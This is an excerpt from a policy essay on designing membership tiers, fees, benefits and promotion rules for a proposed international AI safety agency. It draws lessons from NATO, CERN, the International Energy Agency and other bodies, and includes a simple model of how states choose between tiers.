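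In 2024 NATO's members called Ukraine's path to membership irreversible. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, repeated the word in Kyiv in June 2026 but acknowledged that the members still did not agree on admitting Ukraine, according to European Pravda's *Zelenskyy* (2026). A month later, NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* set out the €70 billion but did not mention Ukrainian membership or Georgia.

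Ukraine can join NATO only if every member consents, so it makes little practical difference whether ten governments object or one does. The number that object may be falling. Alyona Getmanchuk, Ukraine's envoy to NATO, has said that fewer governments now oppose its entry and has described the country as an "invisible future member", the New Europe Center reported.

Sam Greene, an analyst at the think tank CEPA, warned in 2023 that the vague wording would invite game-playing by some members (*NATO offers Ukraine more support but not membership*). Something like this happened in November 2026, 18 years after NATO told Ukraine that it would become a member. American envoys proposed a new condition for membership, that Ukraine give up territory to Russia, according to Zelensky's account in Lucas (2026), *Ukraine War, Day 1,725*. The Jerusalem Post's *Russia rules out Ukraine joining NATO as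 peace talks continue* reported that Russia rejected Ukrainian membership anyway.

### Russia: an equal seat in a separate council

Russia was too powerful to treat as an ordinary partner, so NATO gave it a separate forum in 1997. People described the arrangement as "a voice not a veto". Lunn judges that the voice had little influence, because Russia had no part in NATO's decisions, and that contacts between soldiers and parliamentarians did not noticeably change Russian attitudes. Russia suspended its participation in 1999 over NATO's bombing of Serbia.

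In 2002 NATO and Russia set up the NATO-Russia Council, where Russia sat as an equal and decisions required consensus. According to NATO (2016), no other partner had received such a privileged offer. The equality applied only within the council, so NATO could still enlarge or use force without Russian consent, and Russia could act without NATO's.

After the war in Georgia, NATO suspended formal meetings of the NATO-Russia Council but decided just seven months later to resume them, as NATO recorded at the time. After Russia annexed Crimea, NATO ended practical cooperation but kept the council for talks between ambassadors. The council last met in January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2025, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that the council no longer existed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO-Russia Council no longer exists, Polish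 foreign minister says* (2025).

The council did not cause Russia's wars, and the threat of losing it was too weak to prevent them. At most it kept a line of communication open, which is useful between nuclear powers. If an AI agency and China could not agree on membership, the agency might offer China a similar council. This could help the two sides exchange warnings, but the agency should not count on it to get China to accept inspections. The agency should also set up emergency contacts under a separate agreement, so that members could suspend the council in a crisis without losing those contacts.

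### What a state might refuse in an AI agency

NATO's method works well for Austria partly because Austria's refusal mostly affects Austria itself, which goes without the protection of Article 5, while NATO loses only the help of one small army. A frontier state that refused a limit on AI training would put other countries at risk from the model the limit was meant to prevent. Developers in the member states would also ask why they should keep to a limit that their main competitor ignored.

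An individual agreement can therefore be a good permanent arrangement for a state with little frontier capability. For the United States or China it would be a fallback, though possibly a valuable one.

| What the state refuses | What it might still accept | What the agency would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Declaring large data centres, reporting trade in AI chips, opening some named civilian sites | Assurance that there is no undeclared training |
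| Limits on training | Giving notice of the largest training runs and of the release of dangerous models | Any power to stop them |
| Information on models | Reporting serious incidents, running the agency's safety tests itself and sharing a summary | A way to check the results |

Suppose a state refuses every limit on training but agrees to give 60 days' notice before one of its companies releases a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Hospitals and banks in other countries could use those 60 days to repair their systems. The notice would be worth having even if the state never agreed to anything else.

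The agency should prefer commitments that someone else can check. It can compare a state's report of chip imports with the exporters' records and visit a named site, as IAEA inspectors do in India, Israel and Pakistan. It cannot easily check a summary of safety tests that a government ran on its own country's models. Such a summary may still be useful, but the agency should not relax other precautions because of it.

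Partners should not be free to choose all the terms of their agreements, or they will take the training courses and leave the reporting duties. Every agreement could begin with the same few obligations, as in NATO's Framework Document. For an AI agency, these might be to answer urgent warnings, report serious incidents and refrain from stealing other countries' models. The other terms could vary by state.

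The agency and the state should review the agreement every year, and either should be able to reopen it sooner if AI capabilities change sharply. NATO's four-year cycle would be too slow, because a threshold for reporting training runs would go out of date well before the cycle ended.

### When a promise of membership does harm

Founders who cannot agree on whether to admit a state will be tempted to say that it will join eventually. Saying this does the founders no immediate harm, but it may harm the state later.

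A hypothetical State D hosts several large data centres and buys most of its chips from China. The agency announces that State D will become a full member, without saying when. State D opens its data centres to inspectors and turns down a seat in WAICO to show good faith. China, which does not want the agency's inspectors near its technology, stops selling it chips. One member then blocks State D's admission because of a dispute over fishing rights. State D has now taken on the main duty of membership and antagonised China, but has no vote and no replacement supply of chips.

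The promise would do much less damage if State D had given up nothing for it and no powerful country objected. It might even help reformers in State D's government. The danger comes from asking a state to take risks now for a benefit that any member can postpone indefinitely.

Saying nothing about eventual membership is often safer than promising it without a date. NATO told participants in its Membership Action Plan that participation did not guarantee membership, and eleven of them joined. It gave Ukraine and Georgia an undated promise of membership, and neither has joined. The comparison makes the plan look better than it was, because these were the two countries NATO's members disagreed about most, but the promise did not resolve that disagreement.

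If the founders want to offer more, they should name a condition that the state can meet by itself. Macedonia's condition was clear, but meeting it required the consent of Greece, which was already a member and could hold out for better terms. State D's condition could be to pass a law on AI incidents and complete two inspections.

If the founders cannot agree even on a condition, they can still set a date for a decision. The agreement could require members to vote on State D's application by 1 June 2029, and let State D end the inspections if they reject it or fail to vote. Until then, the agency should give State D whatever protection it needs against retaliation, such as chips from another supplier, and should arrange this before announcing anything.

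## Setting fees and benefits so that states choose the right tier

A state choosing between full membership and a lesser status will compare the fees and duties of each with its benefits. Associates need enough benefits to give a state that refuses the main duties a reason to join, but not so many that full members are tempted to step down. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, publishes unusually detailed figures on what states pay and what they get in return.

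### What CERN's associates pay and receive

At its June 2010 meeting, CERN's governing Council created associate membership and opened full membership to states anywhere in the world (CERN Courier, *CERN Council opens the door to greater integration*, 2010). CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members and 11 associates. CERN also has observers and cooperating states, which are less closely involved.

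| Status | Who holds it | What it pays CERN | Place on the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 24 European countries and Israel | A yearly share based on national income | All sessions, with one vote |
| Associate | Brazil, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Pakistan, Türkiye, Ukraine | A reduced yearly share | All but closed sessions; may speak but not vote |
| Observer | Japan, the United States, the EU, UNESCO | Whatever it agrees for particular projects | Open sessions, and restricted ones for agreed items; no vote |
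| Cooperating state | More than 40 countries, including Canada, China and Iran | Whatever it agrees for particular projects | None |

CERN has standard terms for associates and negotiates little beyond the contribution. These terms appear in its agreement with Cyprus, *Granting of the Status of Associate Member State of CERN* (2026), published in the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus. Cyprus pays 10% of what it would owe as a full member or a minimum amount, whichever is higher. The CERN Council set the minimum at 1 million Swiss francs in 2019 and has raised it in line with CERN's costs since 2020. Other associates can agree to pay more than 10%, depending partly on how many of their scientists use CERN.

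In return, Cypriot firms can bid for CERN contracts and Cypriots can apply for fixed-term jobs and student places. The combined value of those contracts and salaries should not exceed what Cyprus pays in. If the total gets close to that limit, CERN can stop considering Cypriot firms and job applicants until it falls. Cyprus can speak but not vote at the Council and the Finance Committee. If it gives an opinion on something the Finance Committee is voting on, the Council receives that opinion along with the committee's recommendation.

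According to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*, ten associates will provide 44 million francs in 2026, about 3.5% of all contributions. The rules give the largest economies by far the biggest discount. Estonia, a full member, pays 2.07 million francs. An associate with an economy of that size would owe about 207,000 at 10% of the full fee, but the minimum fee means it would pay at least 1 million, almost half of what Estonia pays. India, an associate, pays 18.9 million. If that is 10% of the full fee, full membership would cost India about 189 million, slightly more than Britain pays.

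India's discount makes sense because its institutes use CERN much less than Britain's do. At the end of 2024, Indian institutes had 158 scientists using CERN and British ones had 1,029 (CERN 2024). Without the discount, India would pay the same as Britain. But an AI agency that copied the formula would give its biggest discounts to large economies, which are the most likely to have frontier AI and so are the states whose full duties matter most.

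#### Lithuania's account

CERN's *Procurement Overview for Lithuania* (2020) sets out what one associate got for its money.

| Swiss francs | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania's contribution | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Contracts for Lithuanian firms | 61,000 | 120,000 |
| Lithuanian staff at CERN | 166,000 | 450,000 |
| Allowance left unused | 773,000 | 430,000 |

Lithuania was a new associate in 2019 and had only two active contracts. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* shows that it has now reached the ceiling of its allowance for 2026, as have Cyprus, Latvia, Pakistan and Ukraine. All five pay about 2 million francs or less.

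The ceiling has become a nuisance for these countries. Latvia's industry representative told Labs of Latvia in *Science Grows* (2026) that most of the country's contribution goes on salaries for Latvians at CERN, which leaves less for its firms. Estonia had the same trouble when it was an associate. *ILO perspective* (2025), a presentation on the two countries' dealings with CERN, describes large contracts as "unreachable" for a state with a tiny fee.

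Estonia became a full member of CERN in August 2024, which removed the ceiling and gave it a vote. According to CERN's 2024 budget figures, it had been due to pay 1.46 million Swiss francs that year, on the higher scale for associates preparing for membership. It now pays about 600,000 francs more, which seems cheap for what it gained. Latvia plans to become a full member in 2029. India has much less reason to do so because it would face a bill ten times as large.

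An associate's fee at CERN buys contracts, jobs and a seat at the Council. Access to the experiments does not depend on the fee, because universities and funding agencies from any country can join an experiment if they help to pay for it. American institutes had 2,101 scientists using CERN in 2024, more than institutes in any member state, although the United States is only an observer. All the associates together had 602. An AI agency could similarly open its safety research to good scientists from anywhere and reserve other benefits for states that accept duties.

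### A small model of the choice

A small model shows how generous an associate tier can be before full members start leaving for it. The model has three imaginary states, A, B and C, which are unrelated to those in the earlier examples. Each state chooses the status that gives it the largest benefit after costs.

- Staying outside is worth 1 to any state.
- Full membership brings benefits of 10. Its duties cost State A 7 and State B 11. They cost State C only 1, because C has no frontier capability and most of the duties do not yet apply to it.
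- Associate status brings benefits of *b* and costs 2 in fees and lighter duties.

As a full member, A is left with 10 − 7 = 3 and B with 10 − 11 = −1. As an associate, either is left with *b* − 2. B's best alternative to associate status is staying outside, worth 1, so it becomes an associate if *b* − 2 > 1, or *b* > 3. A's best alternative is full membership, worth 3, so it stays a full member if *b* − 2 < 3, or *b* < 5. The founders get A as a full member and B as an associate only if *b* is between 3 and 5.

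| Associate benefits (*b*) | Value of an associate seat | A chooses | B chooses | C chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Full membership | To stay outside | Full membership |
| 4 | 2 | Full membership | Associate status | Full membership |
| 6 | 4 | Associate status | Associate status | Full membership |

Below 3, B stays outside and the agency gets nothing from it. Above 5, A also gives up its full duties, leaving C, which has nothing to inspect, as the only full member. B has no preference at exactly 3, and A has none at exactly 5.

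C is left with 9 as a full member and would choose full membership at any value of *b* below 11, which is more than full members receive. If the founders offered C only an associate seat with *b* at 4, it would probably accept, since 2 is better than 1. But C would be 7 worse off than as a full member, and the agency would have refused full membership to a state willing to accept every duty. A slightly better offer from a rival body might then keep C out of the agency.

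Charging associates more does not make the founders' task easier. If the cost of associate status rises from 2 to 3, *b* has to lie between 4 and 6, so the range moves up but stays the same width. That width is the difference between what A gets from full membership and what it gets from staying outside, here 3 − 1 = 2. To widen the range, the founders must make full membership better for A or make staying outside worse.

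*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal that would make staying outside worse. An international body would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If this cut the value of staying outside from 1 to 0, the range for *b* would be 2 to 5. If it cut the value to −2, even full membership would be better for B than staying outside. A government that joined to avoid the trade restrictions would want to leave, or cheat, as soon as it safely could.

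### How the model could mislead

The gap between A and B makes the answer look neater than it would be in practice, where states' duty costs would fall all along the scale. Without an associate tier, every state whose duties cost less than 9 would become a full member, but with an associate tier where *b* is 4, only those with costs below 8 would. The tier would bring in some states that would otherwise stay outside, but any state with costs between 8 and 9 would choose it over full membership. Founders should expect to lose a few full members to any associate tier worth joining, and the loss is serious if those few have frontier AI.

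The model also assumes that one government's choice does not affect another's, but when a full member steps down, the others may receive less information and have to cover more of the budget. If several members stepped down and the benefits of full membership fell from 10 to 7 as a result, State A's net benefit would fall to zero and it would step down too, even though the terms for associates had not changed.

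States will also value the same benefit differently, which can help the founders. If B would get 4 from a package of benefits but A would get only 2, the agency can offer it to associates without tempting A to become one. Courses for officials might work this way, because a country with many AI specialists would gain little from the courses.

The model also omits what the agency gains. B's duties may cost 11 because it has large AI developers and refuses to let anyone inspect them. The agency could still benefit from the incident reports B sends as an associate, but it would not get the inspections it wanted most.

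Nobody will know the real numbers, and governments will exaggerate their costs to get better terms. Starting with a modest associate package is safer, because adding a benefit later is much easier than taking one away. The agency can offer more if no reluctant state joins, but if the package is so generous that full members start to leave, it may be too late to get them back.

### What an AI agency could offer

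*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the benefits that leading AI states could share into three groups: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. It suggests that these states could offer some of the benefits to countries that join safety agreements, following the example of the "Atoms for Peace" programme, which linked help with civilian nuclear technology to limits on its dangers.

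Using benefits as an inducement raises a moral objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. One of their examples is the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Many people died as a result.

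One of their arguments rests on human rights and is strongest where people depend on a technology for basic needs. They accept that many ordinary uses of AI are not yet that important, so on this argument the agency could reserve a share of its compute for members without doing much wrong. But it should not withhold a flood forecast because a government refused inspections, since the people at risk probably had no say in the refusal.

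The agency should send urgent warnings and the accompanying fixes to everyone, for its members' own safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a cross-border reporting system for AI and cites the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents as a precedent. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

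In the model, sharing warnings with everyone has a small drawback. If warnings are worth 1, giving them to outsiders raises the value of staying outside from 1 to 2, so *b* must lie between 4 and 5. The agency should accept this drawback and make full membership more attractive in some other way.

| Benefit | Everyone | Associates | Full members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident information | Urgent warnings and fixes | Detailed reports, in exchange for their own | The same |
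| Training for officials | How to act on a warning and report an incident | Longer courses, for a fee | Longer courses, free for poorer members |
| Compute | Small grants for safety research | Up to the value of the state's fee | According to need, from the common budget |
| Access to models | Whatever companies offer the public | Places for vetted users on joint projects | First claim on places for vetted users |
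| Evaluation results | Public summaries | Some restricted and confidential results | Most restricted and confidential results |

#### Compute

Compute is fairly easy to reserve if the agency provides it through the cloud, because the agency can increase, reduce or withdraw a user's access. Chips shipped abroad are much harder to recover. Dennis and colleagues point out that compute is of limited use without people who know how to use it, so the agency may have to train users as well. They also warn that shared compute could help someone build a dangerous system, and suggest that cloud providers could classify what users run to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

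CERN's ceiling, which limits an associate's benefits to what it pays, would work well for rich associates. A state that paid €2 million a year could draw up to €2 million of compute, so full members would not subsidise it. The ceiling would not help a poor state, because the state could get back no more than it paid. Poor states without frontier AI should usually be full members, with low dues and compute according to need. The agency should also count salaries separately from compute, so that hiring a few specialists from a small country does not use up that country's allowance, as it does for Latvian firms at CERN.

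Board members will be tempted to give compute to their friends. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends published eligibility criteria and independent review for shared public compute, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

#### Access to models

People in most countries can already use the leading public models, so access to them gives nobody a reason to join. Access to restricted models would be more attractive, but the agency may be unable to promise it. In June 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic's Mythos model over safety concerns, then let the company supply some trusted American firms two weeks later, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day, as Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos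 to some US companies* (2026). An associate that had joined hoping to use such models could not have changed either decision. The treaty should promise only the access that the developers' home governments have agreed to in writing.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes restricting frontier systems to vetted organisations and letting anyone use much weaker ones. Vetting seems a better basis for access than nationality, because a careless laboratory in a member state is more dangerous than a careful one in a non-member state. A state's tier could determine how many organisations it may nominate, and the agency could apply the same vetting to all of them.

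*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways a joint project run by the United States and its allies could provide access to its model. Users could reach the model remotely, or a licensed organisation in each participating state could receive a copy and offer access to it. The agency can cut off a remote user in minutes, but it cannot be sure of getting back every copy of a model. It should therefore give associates only remote access, and it would need a very good reason to give full members more.

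#### What to offer a state that has everything

Most of these benefits would be worth little to a frontier state that refuses inspection, because it already has compute, models and trained officials. It might care more about a say in technical standards, or a reliable contact when an incident starts abroad. It might also want the agency's test results on other countries' models, though sharing those is riskier for the agency. For such a state, *b* might fall below 3 however much the agency spent, so it is better to find out what the state wants before designing the tier.

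#### Keeping the promise

Promised benefits may never arrive, and Dennis and colleagues doubt that potential recipients will trust the leading AI states to deliver them, partly because rich countries have often broken their promises on aid. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Dennis and colleagues also warn that donors could use the benefits to force unrelated concessions, or withdraw them once a country depends on them.

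A state that opens its data centres in return for compute cannot undo the inspection if the compute never comes. Donors could therefore pay for the first three years in advance, into a fund that the agency controls, and the state's new duties would begin once the money was there. If the fund ran out, the duties linked to it could lapse after a year's notice. The treaty could also forbid donors from attaching conditions unrelated to AI.

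### Grading confidential results

Under the CERN Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), every paper for a meeting is confidential at first and goes only to those entitled to attend. At the end of each session, the Council grades its papers as public, restricted or confidential. Associates can attend restricted sessions and so receive the papers for them, but they do not normally receive papers from closed sessions.

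An AI agency could use similar grades and add a fourth for material that very few people should see. Suppose its evaluators find that a new model can break into a type of control system that water companies use in 40 countries.

| Grade | What it would contain | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The model failed a cybersecurity test, and its developer is working on a fix | Everyone |
| Restricted | The model's scores, the general test method and the type of system at risk | Full members, and associates that take part in evaluations |
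| Confidential | Technical details of the flaw | Full members that pass the agency's security test, and associates that pass it and work on that evaluation |
| Sealed | A working version of the attack | Named evaluators, and the few people at the developer who need it to fix the model |

A state's tier would determine which grades it could apply to read, but even a full member that failed the security test would have to wait until its security improved. This might embarrass its government, but would also give it a reason to spend money on security.

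All 40 countries would still get a warning and repair instructions, which should reveal as little as possible about the attack. If the instructions inevitably revealed the flaw, the agency should send them everywhere at the same time.

CERN's practice of keeping papers confidential until a meeting ends would be too slow for warnings. An official on duty should be able to release a warning within hours, without asking the board. The practice is sensible for detailed results, because the agency cannot make them secret again after publishing them.

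Governments on the board will sometimes want to keep results secret for bad reasons, such as protecting a company at home from embarrassment. CERN's rules allow a confidential grade for political, legal, commercial, security "or other reasons", which would cover almost any such result. The agency's technical staff should assign the grades, using a published list of grounds, and every restricted or confidential result should have an expiry date. The details of the water flaw might become public 90 days after the last affected country installs the fix, unless the staff give a written reason to wait.

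Associates also need to be able to join discussions that concern them. Under the European Molecular Biology Laboratory's rules (EMBL, 2021), only full members' delegates normally attend closed sessions, but the chair can invite associates if the council agrees. An AI agency should automatically invite an associate when the session concerns a model from a developer in that country, because its government may be the only one with the legal power to stop the model's release.

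## Rules for moving between tiers

An associate that has paid its fees and protected the agency's secrets for ten years may well want a vote. Drafters must decide in advance whether associate status is a step toward full membership or a status a state can keep permanently. The rules must also cover who can start a review of a state's status, what vote decides the outcome, whether there is a time limit, and how the agency can suspend or end the status.

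The International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the nuclear inspectors at the IAEA, left most of the rules for moving between tiers undecided when it created an associate tier in 2015. India, one of its largest associates, has since asked for full membership, but the IEA's founding treaty provides no way to grant it.

### How the IEA's rules kept out China and India

A group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974, a year after Arab oil producers cut off supplies to some of them. Members agreed to keep emergency stocks of oil and to act together in a shortage. Only OECD members could join, which made sense at the time because the OECD included most of the big importers. China was a net oil exporter in 1974 and India used fairly little oil, but China is now the world's largest importer and India the third-largest consumer. Neither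 is in the OECD.

The IEA's *Membership* page still makes OECD membership a condition. A candidate must also have:

- oil stocks equal to 90 days of its net imports in the previous year
- a programme that could cut its oil use by up to 10%
- laws for running emergency measures and making oil companies report
- the means to contribute its share when members respond to a shortage together

The IEA's executive director assesses whether the country can do all this, and the Governing Board, where all members sit, decides.

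The rule on stocks exists because a member with no oil in store would depend on everyone else's in a crisis. Meeting the rule is expensive, but a government can do it by building tanks and filling them. A government can't get into the OECD through its oil policy, however, and a single OECD member can block an applicant for reasons unrelated to oil.

The Governing Board admits new members by a majority weighted partly by oil consumption, and no country can block that vote alone. In the 2022 text of the treaty, even the United States had only 45 of the 190 combined votes, and a majority needed 60%. But the members must then agree unanimously on how to adjust everyone's voting weights, which gives each of them a veto. If India joined, existing members would have to give up a noticeable share of the votes, because India uses more oil than Japan, which has 14 of the 100 votes that depend on consumption.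 Removing the condition that members belong to the OECD would also take unanimity.

### What associates receive

In the IEA's *Joint Declaration* (2013), Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa announced their interest in an association with the agency. Two years later, China, Indonesia and Thailand became the first associates. The declaration that created the status, IEA (2015), calls it "a non-binding and progressive relationship".

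Associates can attend ministerial meetings and the groups that deal with emergencies, the oil market, long-term policy and energy research, but the Governing Board is not listed. They get priority for training, temporary posts on the IEA's staff and its technology programmes. In return, they said they intended to build emergency reserves, "taking into consideration the respective domestic circumstances", but did not commit to a quantity or date. The IEA's *Association countries* says that the relationship will develop through joint consultations but sets no date for a review.

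Fourteen countries are now associates of the International Energy Agency (IEA): Argentina, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand, Ukraine and Viet Nam. Viet Nam joined in February 2026. The Governing Board approved Nigeria's admission in June. Nigeria is the first associate from the oil exporters' group OPEC, according to S&P Global's *Nigeria joins International Energy Agency as association country* (2026). Brazil became an associate in 2017, but the IEA now counts it as a candidate for membership.

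The IEA says that its "family" of members, candidates and associates accounts for over 80% of global energy demand, up from 40% in 2015. This growth helps its statistics and analysis much more than its emergency planning, because only the 32 full members have to hold 90 days of stocks.

### India's request

India became an associate in March 2017, signed a strategic partnership in January 2021 and applied for full membership in October 2023, according to Energy Monitor (2024). In February 2024, ministers from the 31 countries that were then members agreed to start discussions, IEA (2024) announced.

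Two weeks later an EU official said that the EU supported closer ties with India "within the existing legal framework", according to S&P Global's *EU supports IEA's closer ties with India 'within existing legal framework'* (2024). That framework includes the OECD condition, and any EU country in the IEA could block an amendment. Nobuo Tanaka, a former head of the IEA, told S&P Global that the members could either amend the treaty or, without amending it, give India a "quasi-full membership", which would also need unanimity. Norway is a partial precedent because it has taken part under a special agreement since the 1970s. But Norway belongs to the OECD, so its agreement did not have to bypass that condition.

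India does not meet the stock rule either. *India needs to move from ad hoc crisis response* (Mohanty, 2026) puts the country's storage at about 74 days of net imports. The government's strategic reserve provides 9.5 of those days, and state-run oil companies provide the rest. To reach 90 days, India would need about 22% more storage and would have to keep the tanks full. If imports grew by 5% a year, the same tanks would cover only 67 days after two years.

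In February 2026 IEA ministers "welcomed recent developments" in the discussions with India, according to the IEA. At the same meeting they invited Colombia to become a member and opened the formal accession process for Brazil. India was not among the six countries the IEA listed as candidates that June, and it has now waited three years since applying.

Brazil sent its request in September 2025, almost two years after India, and entered the process five months later (IEA, 2026). It most likely entered this quickly because it is also negotiating to join the OECD, while India is not, although the IEA does not give this as the reason. Brazil also exports more oil than it imports, so a rule based on net imports should be easier for it to meet.

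Entering the process does not guarantee quick membership. Colombia's energy minister said the work had taken more than four years (IEA, 2026). In December 2020, the IEA's earlier *Membership* page listed Chile and Lithuania as seeking membership. Lithuania was a member by 2022, but Chile is still a candidate, even though it has been in the OECD since 2010.

### Who stayed by choice and who had to wait

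Switzerland became an observer at the UN in 1946 and stayed one for 56 years by its own choice. Its government proposed full membership in 1986, but about three-quarters of voters rejected it, largely because they thought it would compromise Swiss neutrality. In March 2002 about 55% voted in favour, and the UN admitted Switzerland that September.

Timor-Leste waited more than fourteen years for its application to join the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to succeed. It became independent in 2002, soon had observer status, and applied for membership in March 2011. ASEAN takes decisions by consensus, and some members, reportedly including Singapore, doubted that such a poor country could staff its hundreds of meetings a year. In November 2022, more than eleven years after the application, ASEAN's leaders agreed in principle to admit Timor-Leste and let it observe all their meetings.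 In May 2023 they adopted a roadmap of what it had to do to join, and it became a member about two and a half years later, in October 2025.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, created a partner category at its summit in Kazan in October 2024. Malaysia and Thailand had applied for full membership that summer and became partners instead. Indonesia was due to become a partner on 1 January 2025, but it became a full member five days later because the leaders had already approved its membership in 2023. BRICS had ten partners by June 2025. It has no founding treaty and gave its partners no timetable for promotion, so a partner can become a full member only when all the existing members agree.

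The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security and economic body whose largest powers are China and Russia, used to have two tiers below membership, observers and dialogue partners. Belarus passed through both, becoming a dialogue partner in 2010, an observer in 2015 and a member in 2024. At their Tianjin summit in September 2025, the SCO's leaders merged the two tiers into a single category of partner and added Laos, bringing the total to 17. The merger removed a step from the route to membership and left Mongolia, an observer since 2004, with the same title as Laos.

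The table splits each state's time in the lower status into the years before and after it asked to become a full member. Figures are rounded and run to December 2026.

| State and lower status | Before it asked | After it asked | By choice or held back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, UN observer | 56 | Under 1 | By choice |
| Mongolia, SCO observer, then partner | 22 | Has not asked | By choice |
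| China, IEA associate | 11 | Has not asked | Apparently by choice |
| Brazil, IEA associate, then candidate | 8 | 1 so far | By choice until 2025 |
| India, IEA associate | 7 | 3 so far | By choice until 2023, then held back |
| Timor-Leste, ASEAN observer | 9 | 15 | Held back |
| Iran, SCO observer | 3 | 15 | Held back |

China's row is the least certain. The OECD condition would exclude China even if it wanted to apply, and a government that expects a refusal may never apply.

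### A condition the state cannot meet

India could hold enough oil stocks to meet the International Energy Agency's requirement and still not qualify for membership. Iran had a similar problem at the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which adopted a rule in 2010 against admitting countries under UN sanctions. The UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran in January 2016, but the SCO didn't start the admission process until 2021 and finished it in 2023, so the rule explains only part of the wait.

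An AI agency should avoid making membership of another organisation a condition for moving between tiers. Its rules could also include an equivalence clause, letting the board accept a different way of meeting a condition if it serves the same purpose. The IEA already does this for oil stocks. A member can count oil it stores in another country if that country's government has agreed not to obstruct its transfer in an emergency. An AI agency might accept a shared regional institute, as Adan and colleagues suggested for the institutes' network.

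The drawback is that members will use the clause to help their friends. A board that wanted to admit a particular ally might accept a two-person office as the equivalent of an institute. The agency's technical staff should therefore publish an assessment before the vote, though a determined majority could ignore it. Dropping the OECD condition would also mean that the agency had to examine each applicant itself. The condition gives the IEA an easy way to select governments that already publish reliable statistics and are used to working together.

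The rules need a separate clause for conditions that get harder to meet over time. If an applicant must be able to test the most advanced models, it could spend three years training staff and then find that newer models require skills they lack. The agency could keep an applicant's conditions unchanged for three years from the date of application. Some applicants would then become members with outdated skills, so they should have to meet the current standard within two years of joining.

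### One member's veto

Armenia and Azerbaijan both wanted to become full members of the SCO in 2025, and neither did. Azerbaijani media blamed India, which is on poor terms with Azerbaijan because Azerbaijan supports Pakistan. Pakistan reportedly opposed Armenia. Better preparation by the applicants would not have settled either quarrel. Georgia and Ukraine have the same difficulty at NATO.

If a single objection can block an applicant, approval is much less likely in a large agency. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, with 40 members, and about 5% with 150. The true chances would be somewhat better, because allies tend to object together.

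Admitting members by a three-quarters vote would prevent a single member from blocking a candidate. But an outvoted member would then have to work with a state it distrusts, and at an AI agency that could mean sharing information about dangerous models. If the outvoted member is the United States or China, it might stop reporting to the agency or leave.

If a World Trade Organization member objects to a newcomer, it can refuse to apply the WTO's agreements to that newcomer, provided it gives notice before the other members approve the newcomer's terms. Turkey did this when Armenia joined in 2003, so Armenia became a member despite the dispute. An AI agency could let an objecting member withhold its own confidential evaluation results from the newcomer for five years. It should not let the member withhold urgent warnings or refuse inspectors because of their nationality. Even this limited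 version would leave some members knowing less than others, which would be awkward if the withheld results concerned a model that people in the new member state were using.

### No date for a decision

At the IEA, a government that wants to move to a higher tier first requests it by letter. The members can then discuss the request with no time limit. Ministers welcomed progress with India in 2024 and again in 2026, and did not have to accept or reject its request either time.

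An AI agency could require its staff to publish an assessment within nine months of an application and its board to vote within another three. If the board rejected the application, it would have to name the conditions the state had not met and set a date for the next vote. This would be stronger than the OECD's rule, which requires a committee to explain its neglect of a regular invitee only after four years.

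The clause also has to cover what happens if the board ignores the deadline. Members would never agree to automatic admission for a state with frontier AI, although the prospect would get their attention. If the application simply lapsed, any group that could keep the vote off the agenda would have a veto. A reasonable compromise is to let the applicant drop any extra duties it took on as a candidate. The risk of losing inspections that the agency values would give members a reason to vote on time.

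Deadlines can also lead to bad decisions. If the IEA had been required to vote on India in October 2024, it would almost certainly have said no, because the treaty allowed no other answer. A formal rejection might have ended talks that could still produce a special status for India. The applicant, but not the board, should therefore be able to postpone the vote.

### Comfort in the lower tier

CSIS's *India Joins International Energy Agency as an Association Country* points out that India, as a non-member, is exempt from the 90-day stock requirement. India still benefits when IEA members release oil, because the extra supply lowers the world price for every buyer. An associate in that position also gets training and data, and therefore has little reason to take on the duties of membership. India applied for membership anyway, so these benefits do not always stop an associate from seeking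 to move up.

The simplest rule would end associate status after a fixed period, such as eight years, unless the state applied for full membership. But this might drive away states that would otherwise join later. If the UN had limited observer status to 40 years, Switzerland's would have ended in 1986, the year its voters rejected membership by three to one. The UN would probably have lost a cooperative observer, which in fact joined voluntarily 16 years later.

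The agency should set a time limit only for associates that have declared that they want full membership. CERN already distinguishes these states from other associates and charges them more. A candidate that had not qualified after eight years could become an ordinary associate, with lower fees and no promise of a further vote. Governments would find this embarrassing, so some would avoid declaring themselves candidates.

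For the others, it matters much more whether their AI industry has changed. A state with no large data centres can remain an associate for 50 years without harming anyone. If it builds one that could train a frontier model, the agency's staff should be able to start a review themselves, because the government would be slow to request one. The state would then have a year to accept the inspection duties for that site or lose its access to confidential results. It might choose to give up that access, so it is safer to write the duty into the associate's original agreement, like the scaled duties of full members.

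### Suspending or ending a status

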